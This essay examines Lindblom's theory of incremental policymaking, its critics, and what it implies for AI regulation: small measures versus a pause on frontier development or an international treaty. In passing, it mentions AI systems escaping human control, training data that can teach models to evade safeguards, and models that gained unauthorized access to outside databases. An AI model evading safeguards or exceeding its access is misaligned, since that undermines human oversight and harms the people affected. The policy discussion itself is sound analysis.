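# Lindblom's "muddling through" as an argument in AI policy

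## What Lindblom meant by muddling through

Governments and researchers disagree about how to control advanced AI. Some want small measures that regulators can revise as evidence comes in. Others want to start with a pause on training or releasing AI systems above some level of capability, or with a treaty that imposes one.

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale University, set out the reasoning behind the small measures in a 1959 article for the journal *Public Administration Review*. People in AI policy who reason the same way seldom mention Lindblom, but the article is among the best known in the study of government. Jonathan Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, counted more than 40 anthologies that had reprinted it and 8,431 citations by March 2014. "Muddling through" is usually a mildly insulting term for getting by without a plan. Lindblom argued that officials who seem to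 muddle are often following a method, and that this method usually works better for complex problems than the one in the textbooks.

### One official, two methods

*The Science of "Muddling" Through* (Lindblom, 1959) starts with an official who has to make policy on inflation. Under the textbook method, the official lists every value that inflation touches, such as full employment, reasonable business profit, the protection of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash, and works out how much of each is worth giving up for more of another. The official then lists all possible policies, from abolishing prices and markets to a wholly free market, uses economic theory to compare them all, and picks the one that attains the most value. Lindblom called this the root method because it starts again from fundamentals each time. It is also known as comprehensive, or synoptic, analysis.

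The same official could instead take stable prices as the main goal, let one or two others, such as full employment, complicate it, and ignore the rest for now. They would think of a few policies, most of them familiar from earlier arguments, and predict the effects of each from what happened when government last did something similar. One policy might keep prices steadier at some risk to jobs, while another might protect jobs but let prices drift a little. The official picks one, expects it to work only in part, and repeats the process when the results are in. Lindblom called this the method of successive limited comparisons, or the branch method, because it builds outward from the present situation.

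### How the methods differ

The first of Lindblom's five contrasts concerns values. In comprehensive analysis, an official settles the objectives before studying how to reach them. Lindblom doubted that people can do this. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) compares the official to someone buying a car. The buyer works out how much speed, status and good looks matter relative to each other while comparing cars in the showroom, not beforehand, and may discover only there that looks matter to them at all. Policy analysts likewise find it very hard to say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they compare two actual policies.

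If people choose values and policies together, they cannot first fix an end and then look for the means to it. Lindblom argued that this procedure works only where people agree on their values and those values are compatible and stable. In politics, people often disagree about whether something is a means or an end. For example, some legislators want lower taxes for their own sake, while others want them as a way to full employment. The two groups can vote for the same bill, and asking them to agree first on its purpose would only create an unnecessary dispute.

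Lindblom's test of a good policy, in the absence of a prior objective, was whether people agreed on the policy itself. By one account, Congress kept extending old-age insurance because liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programs and conservatives wanted to weaken union demands for private pensions. Labor mediators similarly reported that the two sides in a dispute could agree on a settlement even when they could not agree on criteria for one. Under this test, a critic who names an important objective that a policy fails to meet must also argue that some other policy is preferable.

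This is the easiest of the five contrasts to attack, since a policy can satisfy everyone involved and still rest on a false prediction. Lindblom's defense was that objectives, too, have no validity beyond people's agreement on them. That answers the objection as it applies to values, but not to facts. In a footnote to the 1961 paper, Lindblom came closer to answering the objection about facts, suggesting that the test of a rational decision may be how accurately the decision-maker predicted its outcome.

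The fourth contrast is that the branch method deliberately limits analysis. Officials look only at policies that differ slightly from the present one, so they need to study only the differences. They also leave out some important consequences altogether. Lindblom thought the narrow range of options made political sense because democracies "change their policies almost entirely through incremental adjustments", so bolder policies would not be adopted even if officials studied them. He also argued that small changes resemble things government has already tried, so officials know something about them, whereas the consequences of large changes are unpredictable.

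Finally, comparing policies reduces the need for theory. No theory of juvenile delinquency is good enough to show how schooling, housing, jobs and policing combine to produce it. But Lindblom pointed out that an official choosing between two versions of juvenile court procedure does not need such a theory, and can look at what followed earlier changes in court procedure. Economic theory could predict that an economy without money or prices would misallocate resources, but administrators were not asking about that. It was too imprecise to predict the effects of restricting business mergers.

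The official does this over and over, and Lindblom argues that the repetition protects against serious lasting mistakes. Past steps give some knowledge of what similar steps will do. No single step depends on a prediction beyond anyone's knowledge, because no step has to solve the whole problem. Each new step tests the predictions behind the last one. And the official can often fix an error fairly quickly, more quickly than if the steps were large and far apart, but only if someone notices the error while it can still be undone.

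### Why complete analysis is impossible

Lindblom thought officials were always short of the time and money for thorough analysis. He also made the stronger claim that nobody could complete such an analysis of a really complex problem, even with a large staff and a long deadline.

The example is the soil bank, a federal program of the 1950s that paid farmers to take land out of production. To foresee its effects fully, an official would have to trace how changes in farm income affect migration to the cities, how that migration weakens family ties, how weaker ties affect the need for social security, and how the new spending affects federal and municipal taxes. The official would also have to trace how crop prices affect foreign markets and, through them, the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Each link requires information that no one has, and there are too many links for anyone to follow.

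Lindblom accepted that dividing work among many people eases the limits on what they can grasp, but denied that it removes them. The federal budget of the time came to about $70 billion, and its main document ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings. Some parts of such a problem depend on each other too closely to separate, so they stay with the people at the top. Subordinates also misreport facts, sometimes deliberately, and each subunit develops goals of its own.

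Disagreement about values is a separate obstacle. Even if officials could perfectly predict every consequence of a policy, they would still have to decide how to weigh those consequences. They cannot learn from elections which values to maximize, because people vote for a candidate with a bundle of positions, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign.

Lindblom thought formal methods worked well on small problems with few variables. He quoted Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, who said that such models could capture most of what matters about traffic on the George Washington Bridge but almost nothing of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision. Lindblom thought it was a mistake to apply the same standard to both. An analyst who tries to be complete will still leave things out, and will do so by accident. He also thought that more ambitious analysis could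 make decisions worse, and that some problems are so far beyond analysis that a person would do better to flip a coin.

Bendor judges that Lindblom's case against comprehensive analysis has held up well. The method Lindblom offered in its place has almost disappeared as a single coherent strategy, but its separate parts thrive in many applied fields, often combined with the optimizing techniques he contrasted it with.

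### Who looks after the neglected values

Under Lindblom's method, officials are meant to ignore important consequences of their policies, but he argued that somebody else would take these up. This is called partisan mutual adjustment, in which interested parties coordinate by bargaining and persuading one another, without a central planner.

Lindblom illustrates muddling through with a president who proposes a large highway program to help defense, traffic and economic growth. The proposal leaves out toll-road profits, the balance of funds among the states, the homes in the path of the roads, and much else. When it reaches Congress, state representatives and toll-road authorities speak up, and the parties agree on changes without having to adopt one another's values. Other interests come up later, when officials carry out the program. Years afterward, churchmen notice that people go driving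 on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back, perhaps without connecting the lower attendance with the highways. No participant considered everything, but someone defended each of these values at some point.

Small steps make this easier, because each group can better predict what the others will do next and more easily repair damage already done. Lindblom acknowledged that one agency may still destroy a value before another can act to protect it, but replied that any form of organization can lose values this way, including one that attempts comprehensive planning. In the highway case, the churchmen can be ten years late without serious harm. Lindblom also did not claim that every interest has a sufficiently powerful defender.

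Lindblom ends the 1959 article by admitting more weaknesses in the method. It has no built-in safeguard for all relevant values, and it may lead officials to overlook excellent policies simply because no chain of small steps from the present points toward them. Later critics developed this second objection at length. Lindblom concluded that under this method "policies will continue to be as foolish as they are wise", and claimed only that in many circumstances it would do better than the available alternatives.

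### The restatement of 1979

Twenty years later Lindblom answered the critics in a second article for the same journal, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*. Readers had been using "incrementalism" for several different things, and Lindblom separated them. Incremental politics means changing policy by small steps, whatever analysis lay behind them. Incremental analysis means studying only options that differ slightly from current policy. Either can occur without the other. A government can make a tiny change after years of exhaustive study, or take a drastic step overnight with hardly any. So the impossibility of complete analysis does not by itself rule out large steps. To rule them out, Lindblom also needs the claim that people can predict and correct small changes better than big ones.

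Lindblom then distinguished three kinds of analysis, each wider than the last. Simple incremental analysis is the practice just defined. Disjointed incrementalism combines a short list of familiar options with several other habits: weighing values and facts together, focusing more on present problems than on ideal goals, working by trial, error and revised trial, exploring only some of the important consequences, and dividing the analysis among many partisan participants. Strategic analysis covers any thoughtfully chosen set of shortcuts for a problem too complex to analyze completely. Disjointed incrementalism is one such set, and the 1961 paper had already mentioned others, including the economist Herbert Simon's "satisficing", which means searching for a satisfactory option instead of the best one.

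For Lindblom, analysts must choose between two kinds of incomplete analysis. They can aim for completeness, fall short, and leave gaps wherever time or attention ran out, or they can decide in advance what to leave out and why. In his 1979 article, he recommends the second approach and treats complete analysis as an ideal that misleads people who try to approach it.

### Size of step times frequency of steps

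The most common criticism of incrementalism was that it is conservative because it recommends changing little and slowly. Lindblom replied in 1979 that the speed of change is the size of each step multiplied by how often steps are taken. A quick series of small changes can therefore transform a policy sooner than infrequent large ones.

Suppose one government tightens a rule by 1 unit every quarter, while another makes a single reform of 10 units in four years. At the end of the four years, the incremental government has gone further, having moved 16 units rather than 10.

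The sum also shows what the claim depends on. The first government has to keep taking steps, because if opponents block half of them, the total is 8, less than the single reform achieves. The steps also have to go in the same direction, since three reversals among the sixteen would reduce the total to 10. Timing matters too, because if the second government makes its reform on the first day, the first government does not overtake the second until the eleventh quarter, nearly three years in. That delay is a serious drawback when most of the danger comes early.

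Lindblom expected small steps to be frequent because they do not threaten anyone's fundamental interests and so provoke less resistance. A drastic proposal unites its opponents and may take years to pass, if it passes at all. On this view, incrementalism does not support doing nothing, because a government that leaves its policy alone runs no trials and has no errors to learn from. The method depends on constant action, and someone who invokes it against every proposed measure leaves out the frequent small steps that produce change.

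### What Lindblom conceded

Lindblom acknowledged in the 1979 article that American government fell far short of this picture. Veto powers throughout the system block small changes as well as large ones, so even incremental change is too rare. He thought business had an especially strong veto. Governments need companies to invest and hire, and a government falls when unemployment is high, according to Social Science Works in *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*. Corporations also have far more money, knowledge and organization than other groups. This imbalance undercuts partisan mutual adjustment, because an interest with a weak defender may lose every round of bargaining.

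Lindblom also thought that such adjustment works only on some questions. On ordinary issues, many groups compete and correct one another. The "grand issues", such as the distribution of wealth and the powers of the corporation, mostly stay off the agenda because people have learned to take the existing arrangements for granted, and small steps will not address a question that nobody raises. Partly for this reason, Lindblom wanted speculative and even utopian thinking alongside small-step analysis, to suggest directions that people would not think of while making small adjustments.

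Lindblom allowed that large steps might sometimes be possible, but he expected most of them to fail politically. He thought governments would usually do better to practice incrementalism more skillfully than to abandon it.

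## The case for regulating AI in small steps and against a pause or treaty

Lindblom thought that governments learn more from a series of small steps than from one large step, and that most large steps fail politically anyway. Applied to AI, this reasoning gives an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody can analyze the whole problem of advanced AI in advance.
2. People who disagree about values can still agree on particular measures.
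3. Small measures teach governments something and are easy to correct, while large ones are hard to change.
4. Sweeping measures meet too many vetoes to pass.

The conclusion is that governments should regulate AI in small steps rather than stake their policy on a pause or a treaty. Different writers defend different premises of this argument, and most of these writers do not mention Lindblom.

### What a treaty or a ban would do

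In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely, which could take decades.

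The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Companies had already passed the upper limit by 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had taken about four times that many operations. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with a cluster of more than 16 high-end AI chips, together worth roughly $500,000, would have to move it into a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, since developers could otherwise reach the same capabilities with fewer operations.

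The draft treaty allows for correction. A technical body could revise the thresholds unless the governing council vetoed the change, and member countries would review the whole agreement every three years. Leaving would be harder, because a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a project to build superintelligence.

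In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill with a similar aim. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar therefore want a regulator too, but want development to wait for it.

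### Gikay and the European AI Act

Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University London, cites Lindblom's 1959 and 1979 articles in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (2024) and applies the word "incrementalism" to British AI policy. The British government had proposed that existing regulators each apply five common principles in their own sectors. Gikay lists four components of an incremental approach: rules for each sector, reliance on existing law, evidence of actual harm, and adaptability. These fit fairly well with Lindblom's advice to start from current policy, divide the work among many agencies, and revise the policy as results come in.

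Gikay gives the example of campaigners who wanted British police to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament passed a comprehensive law. A review of six deployments in London between 2016 and 2019 had found a success rate of 19.05%. But Gikay reports that in seven years of use, up to the end of 2023, British police did not wrongly arrest anyone the technology had misidentified, because officers checked the alerts. A ban based on the error rate alone would not have accounted for those checks. Misidentification can still cause harm without an arrest, though, because police can stop and question the wrong person.

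Gikay mainly criticizes the European Union's AI Act, not a pause on frontier development. The act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. The European Commission can add a use only if it falls under one of eight existing headings, and the European Parliament and the Council then have three months, extendable to six, to object. Gikay predicted that the law would be hard to change even if new evidence emerged, partly because of the political message a change would send. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also describes the act as difficult to amend, although the act has mechanisms for adjusting some provisions.

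The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, less than two years after it entered into force. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). This is evidence against the claim that large laws are hard to change. But lawmakers postponed the duties before anyone had to follow them, so the amendment is not evidence that the EU learned by trial and error.

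Gikay also criticizes the British plan as too loose because regulators would have had no legal duty to apply the five principles. Gikay's version of incrementalism needs binding rules and a central authority to monitor them.

### Capacity, resilience and permissionless innovation

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) comes closest to the full argument, although it does not name Lindblom. It proposes that governments avoid restrictive rules for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Companies would report on their most capable models, the law would protect whistleblowers, and agencies would test models and hire experts. The plan is "radical" because governments would spend almost unlimited money on it.

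Their case rests mainly on the first and third premises, that governments predict technology badly and that regulation tends to be harder to reverse than people expect. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They also hold the fourth premise, writing that a treaty against frontier development has "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future". They would oppose such a treaty on its merits too, but Bullock (2026) argues that people who want stricter rules should still prefer this plan to the status quo.

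Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, prefer resilience to what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking. They think restrictions on access to AI would give only a few months' protection before rivals and freely downloadable models caught up. They want governments instead to help hospitals and power grids defend themselves against cyberattacks, and to improve screening of synthetic biology orders.

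This argument is about misuse, but Scher and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems escaping human control. If a system escaped, the company that built it would be directly responsible for the harm. An act of Congress or a ratified treaty would also go through normal lawmaking. A pause that Congress enacted to prevent loss of control would therefore meet only one of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary policy, because it would be precautionary.

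In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", the view that innovators should not need prior approval. When a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, Thierer replied on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, that courts and agencies could use existing law and develop new tools as actual problems arose. He also endorsed a Bloomberg editorial that described innovation as a history of trial and error. The editorial's trial and error is done by companies testing products rather than by governments testing policies, as in Lindblom's method, so a government could follow Thierer's advice and take very few steps.

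### Watney, von Neumann and sudden openings

In a 1955 essay, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive its own technology, thinking of nuclear weapons and climate engineering. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* takes its title and much of its argument from that essay. Von Neumann thought a ban on dangerous technologies would not work, because their useful and harmful sides were too closely intertwined. He also doubted that nations could abolish war, since the resolve for peace after 1918 had lasted only 20 years. He concluded that humanity would have to rely on a long series of small decisions, made from day to day or year to year.

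Lindblom's article came four years later and sounds similar, but von Neumann wanted the decisions to be correct, while Lindblom expected each step to be partly wrong and relied on the next one to repair it. Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is closer to Lindblom. He expects governments to overreact, underreact and measure the wrong things, and wants institutions that can keep their mistakes fixable. Even expert advice can reverse quickly. By Watney's account, AI safety researchers agreed two or three years ago that developers should include alignment research in models' training data, but the emerging view now is that they should leave it out because it can teach models to evade safeguards.

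Yet Watney does not rule out large decisions, and does not want institutions to be "staid and incrementalist". Watney expects policy to change in bursts, as it did after the September 11 attacks, or after Sputnik, when the United States created NASA and DARPA within a year. These changes will probably be much larger than the steps before them, so people should draft laws and build coalitions in advance. Watney also doubts that governments will have a decade for trial and error. In Watney's view, nuclear institutions bore out von Neumann. Those institutions include the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a ban on atmospheric tests, and Watney thinks AI may need treaties too.

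| Writer | Names Lindblom in the work cited? | 1. Too complex to analyze | 2. Agreement on measures | 3. Small steps easier to correct | 4. Vetoes stop large steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gikay | Yes | Yes | Not argued | Yes | Not argued |
| Winter and Bullock | No | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | No | In part | In part | In part | No, vetoes mainly stop resilience |
| Thierer | No | In part | Not argued | Yes, for products | Not argued |
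| Watney | No | Yes | In part | Yes, if steps are fast | No, openings come suddenly |

### Ignorance supports both sides

Scher and colleagues also start from the first premise. They argue that governments should set conservative limits now because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous. Waiting would let chips spread, and once a company had trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people used it as well as how companies trained new ones. Governments also can't be confident that reporting rules and better-staffed agencies will be enough if nobody can foresee what AI will do.

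Doing nothing also has consequences that nobody has fully analyzed. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) compares waiting for clarity to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. It also says that early railway authorities worried about passengers suffocating at more than 20 miles an hour but neglected exploding pressure vessels. Governments can target the wrong danger with small rules as easily as with large ones.

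Winter and Bullock therefore cannot base their conclusion on ignorance alone. They also argue that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, and that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue AI research if democracies restricted it. The second point is stronger against an American pause than against a treaty that includes China. Someone can accept the first point and still favor a pause if they doubt that past technologies are a good guide to AI.

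### Agreement on a measure does not show that it works

Good evidence supports the second premise. According to Winter and Bullock, AI companies did not object to the basic idea when the Biden administration proposed that they report safety test results to the Commerce Department. Kapoor and Narayanan find that people on both sides of their debate favor transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

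But people may agree on a measure because it changes little. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of this in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. They also cite Lindblom, but to explain how American states revise AI policy in stages, not to oppose a pause. They read 49 policy documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. The state's agencies had binding duties to track their own AI systems, but people affected by those systems had no AI-specific right to challenge a decision.

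Similarly, in the federal government, a 2020 requirement that agencies list their uses of AI survived later changes in policy, but a 2024 requirement to notify people and let them opt out lasted only until April 2025. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that governments may win public trust with lists and plans before they protect anyone, though they present this as a risk that others should test. They studied governments' own use of AI, but the concern also applies to frontier companies, which may accept the measures that burden them least. Lindblom's idea of judging a decision by how well officials predicted its outcome would help here if they wrote the prediction down.

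### Vetoes, and how feasibility changes

California gives the fourth premise some support. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put safety requirements on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. The state later enacted SB 53, a smaller measure that mainly requires developers to publish their policies for catastrophic risks and protects some employees who report such risks. Winter and Bullock note that companies were already producing similar documents voluntarily. This helps explain why SB 53 passed, but also suggests that it changed less.

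The cost threshold in SB 1047 would have become obsolete within months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and it had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model. Earlier versions of the bill had used a definition that a regulator could update more easily. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed threshold to reassure startups. If so, bargaining among interested parties, which Lindblom relied on to improve policy, made the bill harder to correct. We also cannot tell from two bills whether SB 53 would have passed without the earlier fight over SB 1047.

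Small measures fail too, as Lindblom conceded in 1979. The Commerce Department's reporting rule would have affected about five companies, and Winter and Bullock estimate that each would have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Watney estimates that a fully capable federal center for testing AI would cost about $84 million a year, and blames inertia and low political interest for the failure to fund one.

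Kapoor and Narayanan find that vetoes are a particular problem for resilience, because resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can impose some restrictions alone. In the United States, a sweeping restriction may therefore be easier to adopt than a coordinated series of small measures. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) describes federal policy in the summer of 2026 as a string of ad hoc deals, with no institution able to measure the risk. A government that works this way takes small steps but has little ability to compare their results.

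Political feasibility can also change within months. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and in February Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a similar position on slowing down, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Winter and Bullock published their judgment about treaties in April. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

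That may remove one veto, but others remain. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on even milder rules, and noted that President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight. And Amodei called for less than a general pause.

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that the conditions for a preventive treaty will ever all be met. After the First World War, the great powers kept building warships for four years despite good arguments for stopping. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the same treaty as a precedent. The treaty shows that an agreement can become possible after years of failure, but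 that good arguments may not be enough to produce one.

### Small steps toward a treaty

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they sketch a path to it in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and start tracking chips. Next they would set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. They would wait until later to test ways of verifying limits and to make those limits binding. The plan is incremental, although it has a fixed goal, which Lindblom's method does not require.

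Domestic rules and treaties also deal with different problems. A country can handle fraud, discrimination and liability through its own laws, but it cannot end a race between states by regulating only its own companies. A treaty would need national agencies to carry out inspections and enforce its limits. In turn, a treaty that slowed the race would make it easier for each country to adopt strict rules without fear of falling behind.

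Scher and colleagues' recommendations for today include testing models, hiring experts and sharing information between laboratories and government. Winter and Bullock want all three. The two groups could support the same bill while disagreeing about where it should lead, as liberals and conservatives did in Lindblom's example of old-age insurance. They agree less about tracking chips worldwide and research into verification. Governments would need both for a treaty and have less reason to pay for them if they have already ruled out a treaty. If they wait to start this work until a treaty becomes politically possible, they may not be able to verify it in time.

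## When trial and error works, and whether AI policy meets the conditions

Trial and error helps only if the last trial is a good guide to the next. Lindblom's critics began asking in the 1960s when this is true, and the anthology *La hechura de las políticas* (Lowi, Allison and colleagues, 1992) collects several of their replies.

Yehezkel Dror, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, answered in a 1964 article, *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* Dror argued that small changes are enough only when three conditions hold together:

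1. Present policy gives satisfactory results, both for officials and for the people it affects.
2. The problem stays much the same.
3. The means of dealing with it stay much the same.

If present policy is bad, slightly better versions of it will still be bad, and a government may do better to accept the risks of a new direction. Dror's examples included racial segregation in the United States and newly independent countries, which could not get rapid growth by adjusting their former rulers' policies. When weapons change, armed forces that only adjust their old plans end up with plans suited to the last war.

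Dror had a similar objection to using agreement as the test of a good policy. In stable conditions, the parties know roughly what a policy will do, so a policy they all accept is unlikely to end in disaster. When conditions change quickly, they may all accept a disastrous policy because none of them understands it. Dror wanted officials to study the consequences first and seek agreement afterward.

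Some AI policy meets these conditions fairly well. By the end of 2023, British police had used live facial recognition for seven years, so regulators had a record to learn from. Frontier AI development meets them less well. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's SB 53, says that once-hypothetical risks have been documented in the year since the law passed. Models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

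People also disagree about whether present policy is satisfactory. Someone who thinks frontier AI could cause human extinction will not be content with slightly better reporting rules.

### Etzioni's two cameras

In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise called mixed scanning, which he compared to watching the weather by satellite. Filming the whole sky in detail would produce more data than anyone could analyze. Filming only the places that had storms recently would miss new storms elsewhere. Etzioni wanted to use one camera to cover the whole sky roughly and another to film in detail wherever the first showed something. In policy, officials use a broad review to set a direction and small decisions to work out the details. They should repeat the review at intervals, and also when conditions have changed or a series of small steps has brought no improvement.

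Etzioni thought Lindblom had underrated the large decisions that give small steps a direction. Without a direction, small steps can end up back where they started. Congress voted modest additions to the space budget for years, but only because it had created a space agency in 1958 and then backed President Kennedy's goals.

Lindblom replied in 1979 that nobody can complete the broad review either, which makes mixed scanning, like disjointed incrementalism, a strategy for incomplete analysis. He welcomed the search for better strategies and rejected only the objection that officials should aim at completeness. This is a large concession, because if a rough review of the whole field can be a sound strategy, his case against comprehensive analysis does not show that governments should consider only options close to present policy. Officials can also consider a pause or a treaty, and compare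 it with the other options as roughly as they compare everything else.

### How small steps get stuck

Suppose a government can choose among seven policies. Each differs slightly from the ones next to it and has a score for how good it is.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

A government that starts at A and moves only when the next policy is better will go to B and then to C. It will stop there because D is worse, so it will never reach G. Policy C is called a local optimum because it is better than its neighbors, though worse than the best policy further away. Lindblom's answer to the charge of conservatism was to take steps more often, but that does not help here because no single step from C is an improvement. A government that compared C with policies three places away would find F, and could then take one more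 small step to G.

Lindblom accepted this objection in 1979 but answered that every other method has serious defects too. The numbers partly support that answer. Real officials do not have the table, and a government that jumped blindly from C to one of the other six policies would get 4.2 on average, less than the 5 it already has. But if it could return to C whenever the new policy turned out worse, the average would rise to 5.8. Bold experiments are therefore much more attractive when a government can undo them.

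Programmers have the same difficulty when a computer searches for a good solution by small improvements, so they often let the program restart somewhere else or accept a worse solution for a while. Bendor, who built a formal model of muddling through in 1995, names three parts of Lindblom's method that are thriving in computer science and operations research: searching nearby options, adapting repeatedly, and drawing on many minds. In *Incrementalism*, he also finds that the evidence has grown stronger since 1959 for two of Lindblom's premises, that individuals can process only so much and that conflicting preferences shape policy. This evidence supports Lindblom's account of why policymaking is difficult more than it supports his remedy.

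### Policies that work only when complete

Some policies yield little until they are nearly finished. Paul Schulman made this argument in *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975), using the American crewed space program as his example. Sending a rocket halfway to the moon does not achieve half the benefit of landing there. Schulman argued that such programs need a large commitment of money and political support from the start, and that they tend to decay if they do not keep growing. Small trials will make these programs look worse than they are, because most of the benefit comes near the end.

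A treaty limiting frontier AI partly fits this description. Suppose four developers could build a dangerous system and three stop. The danger remains, and the three have gained only as much time as the fourth needs to catch up. Someone who observed this partial pause might conclude that pauses do not work, even though this one lacked the full participation that was supposed to make it work. For the same reason, the failure of one country's restrictions would be weak evidence about a treaty that covered all the leading countries.

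But other parts of a treaty are useful earlier. Two governments with a secure communication channel can avoid some misunderstandings even if they never agree on a limit, and inspectors can practice tracking chips before any limit binds. The staged plan that Scher and colleagues sketch relies on these early benefits. The threshold applies to the limit itself, which needs most of the leading developers to take part at once. The threshold also makes the limit a riskier investment, since governments could pay for years of preparation and get little in return if one major country refused to join.

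### Budgets do not always move in small steps

Government budgets used to be a favorite example of incrementalism, because an agency's budget often differs by only about 10 percent from the previous year's. Etzioni reexamined figures from the political scientist Richard Fenno and found about as many changes above 20 percent as below. In 24 cases the budget rose by at least 50 percent, and in seven it at least doubled. American defense spending went from 5 percent of national output in 1950 to 10.3 percent in 1951, after the Korean War began, and stayed between 9 and 11.3 percent from 1954 to 1960. Someone who studied only the later years would see small adjustments and miss the decision that had doubled the share.

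Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones later used the term punctuated equilibrium for this pattern, in which long periods of small change alternate with sudden large ones. *Assessing incrementalism*, a 2011 article in *Policy and Society*, explains that Baumgartner and Jones treat incrementalism as one phase of the process. Officials can attend to only a few problems at a time, so they may neglect a problem for years and then overreact to it. Limited understanding can therefore produce large steps as well as small ones, particularly when politicians want to look decisive and few institutions can stop them.

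These findings weaken the premise that vetoes stop sweeping measures, and they fit Watney's expectation that AI policy will change in bursts. Although they do not show that the large changes were wise, they suggest that a government that plans only small steps may have to take a large one in a hurry and without preparation.

### A threshold that models can slip under

California's SB 53 is a test case for whether the means of regulation stay the same. The law covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, the count includes fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model. Companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

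Legislators used the number of operations as a rough sign of how capable a model is, and it has become rougher. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes training after the initial stage, so these models stay below the line even under California's broad way of counting. A reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more.

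The law still covers Anthropic if the company has trained at least one model above the line, because the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A frontier developer that is large enough must still publish a safety framework, but it does not have to publish the law's transparency report for a model below the line. A newcomer that trained equally capable models efficiently enough to stay below the line would not count as a frontier developer.

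An incrementalist can reply that California only has to change the number, which the law already provides for. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, with the first report due on January 1, 2027. That is four weeks after Kaplan's article appeared. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. A count of operations does well on the first two criteria. A test of what the finished model can do would measure the danger better, but a company cannot run it before training.

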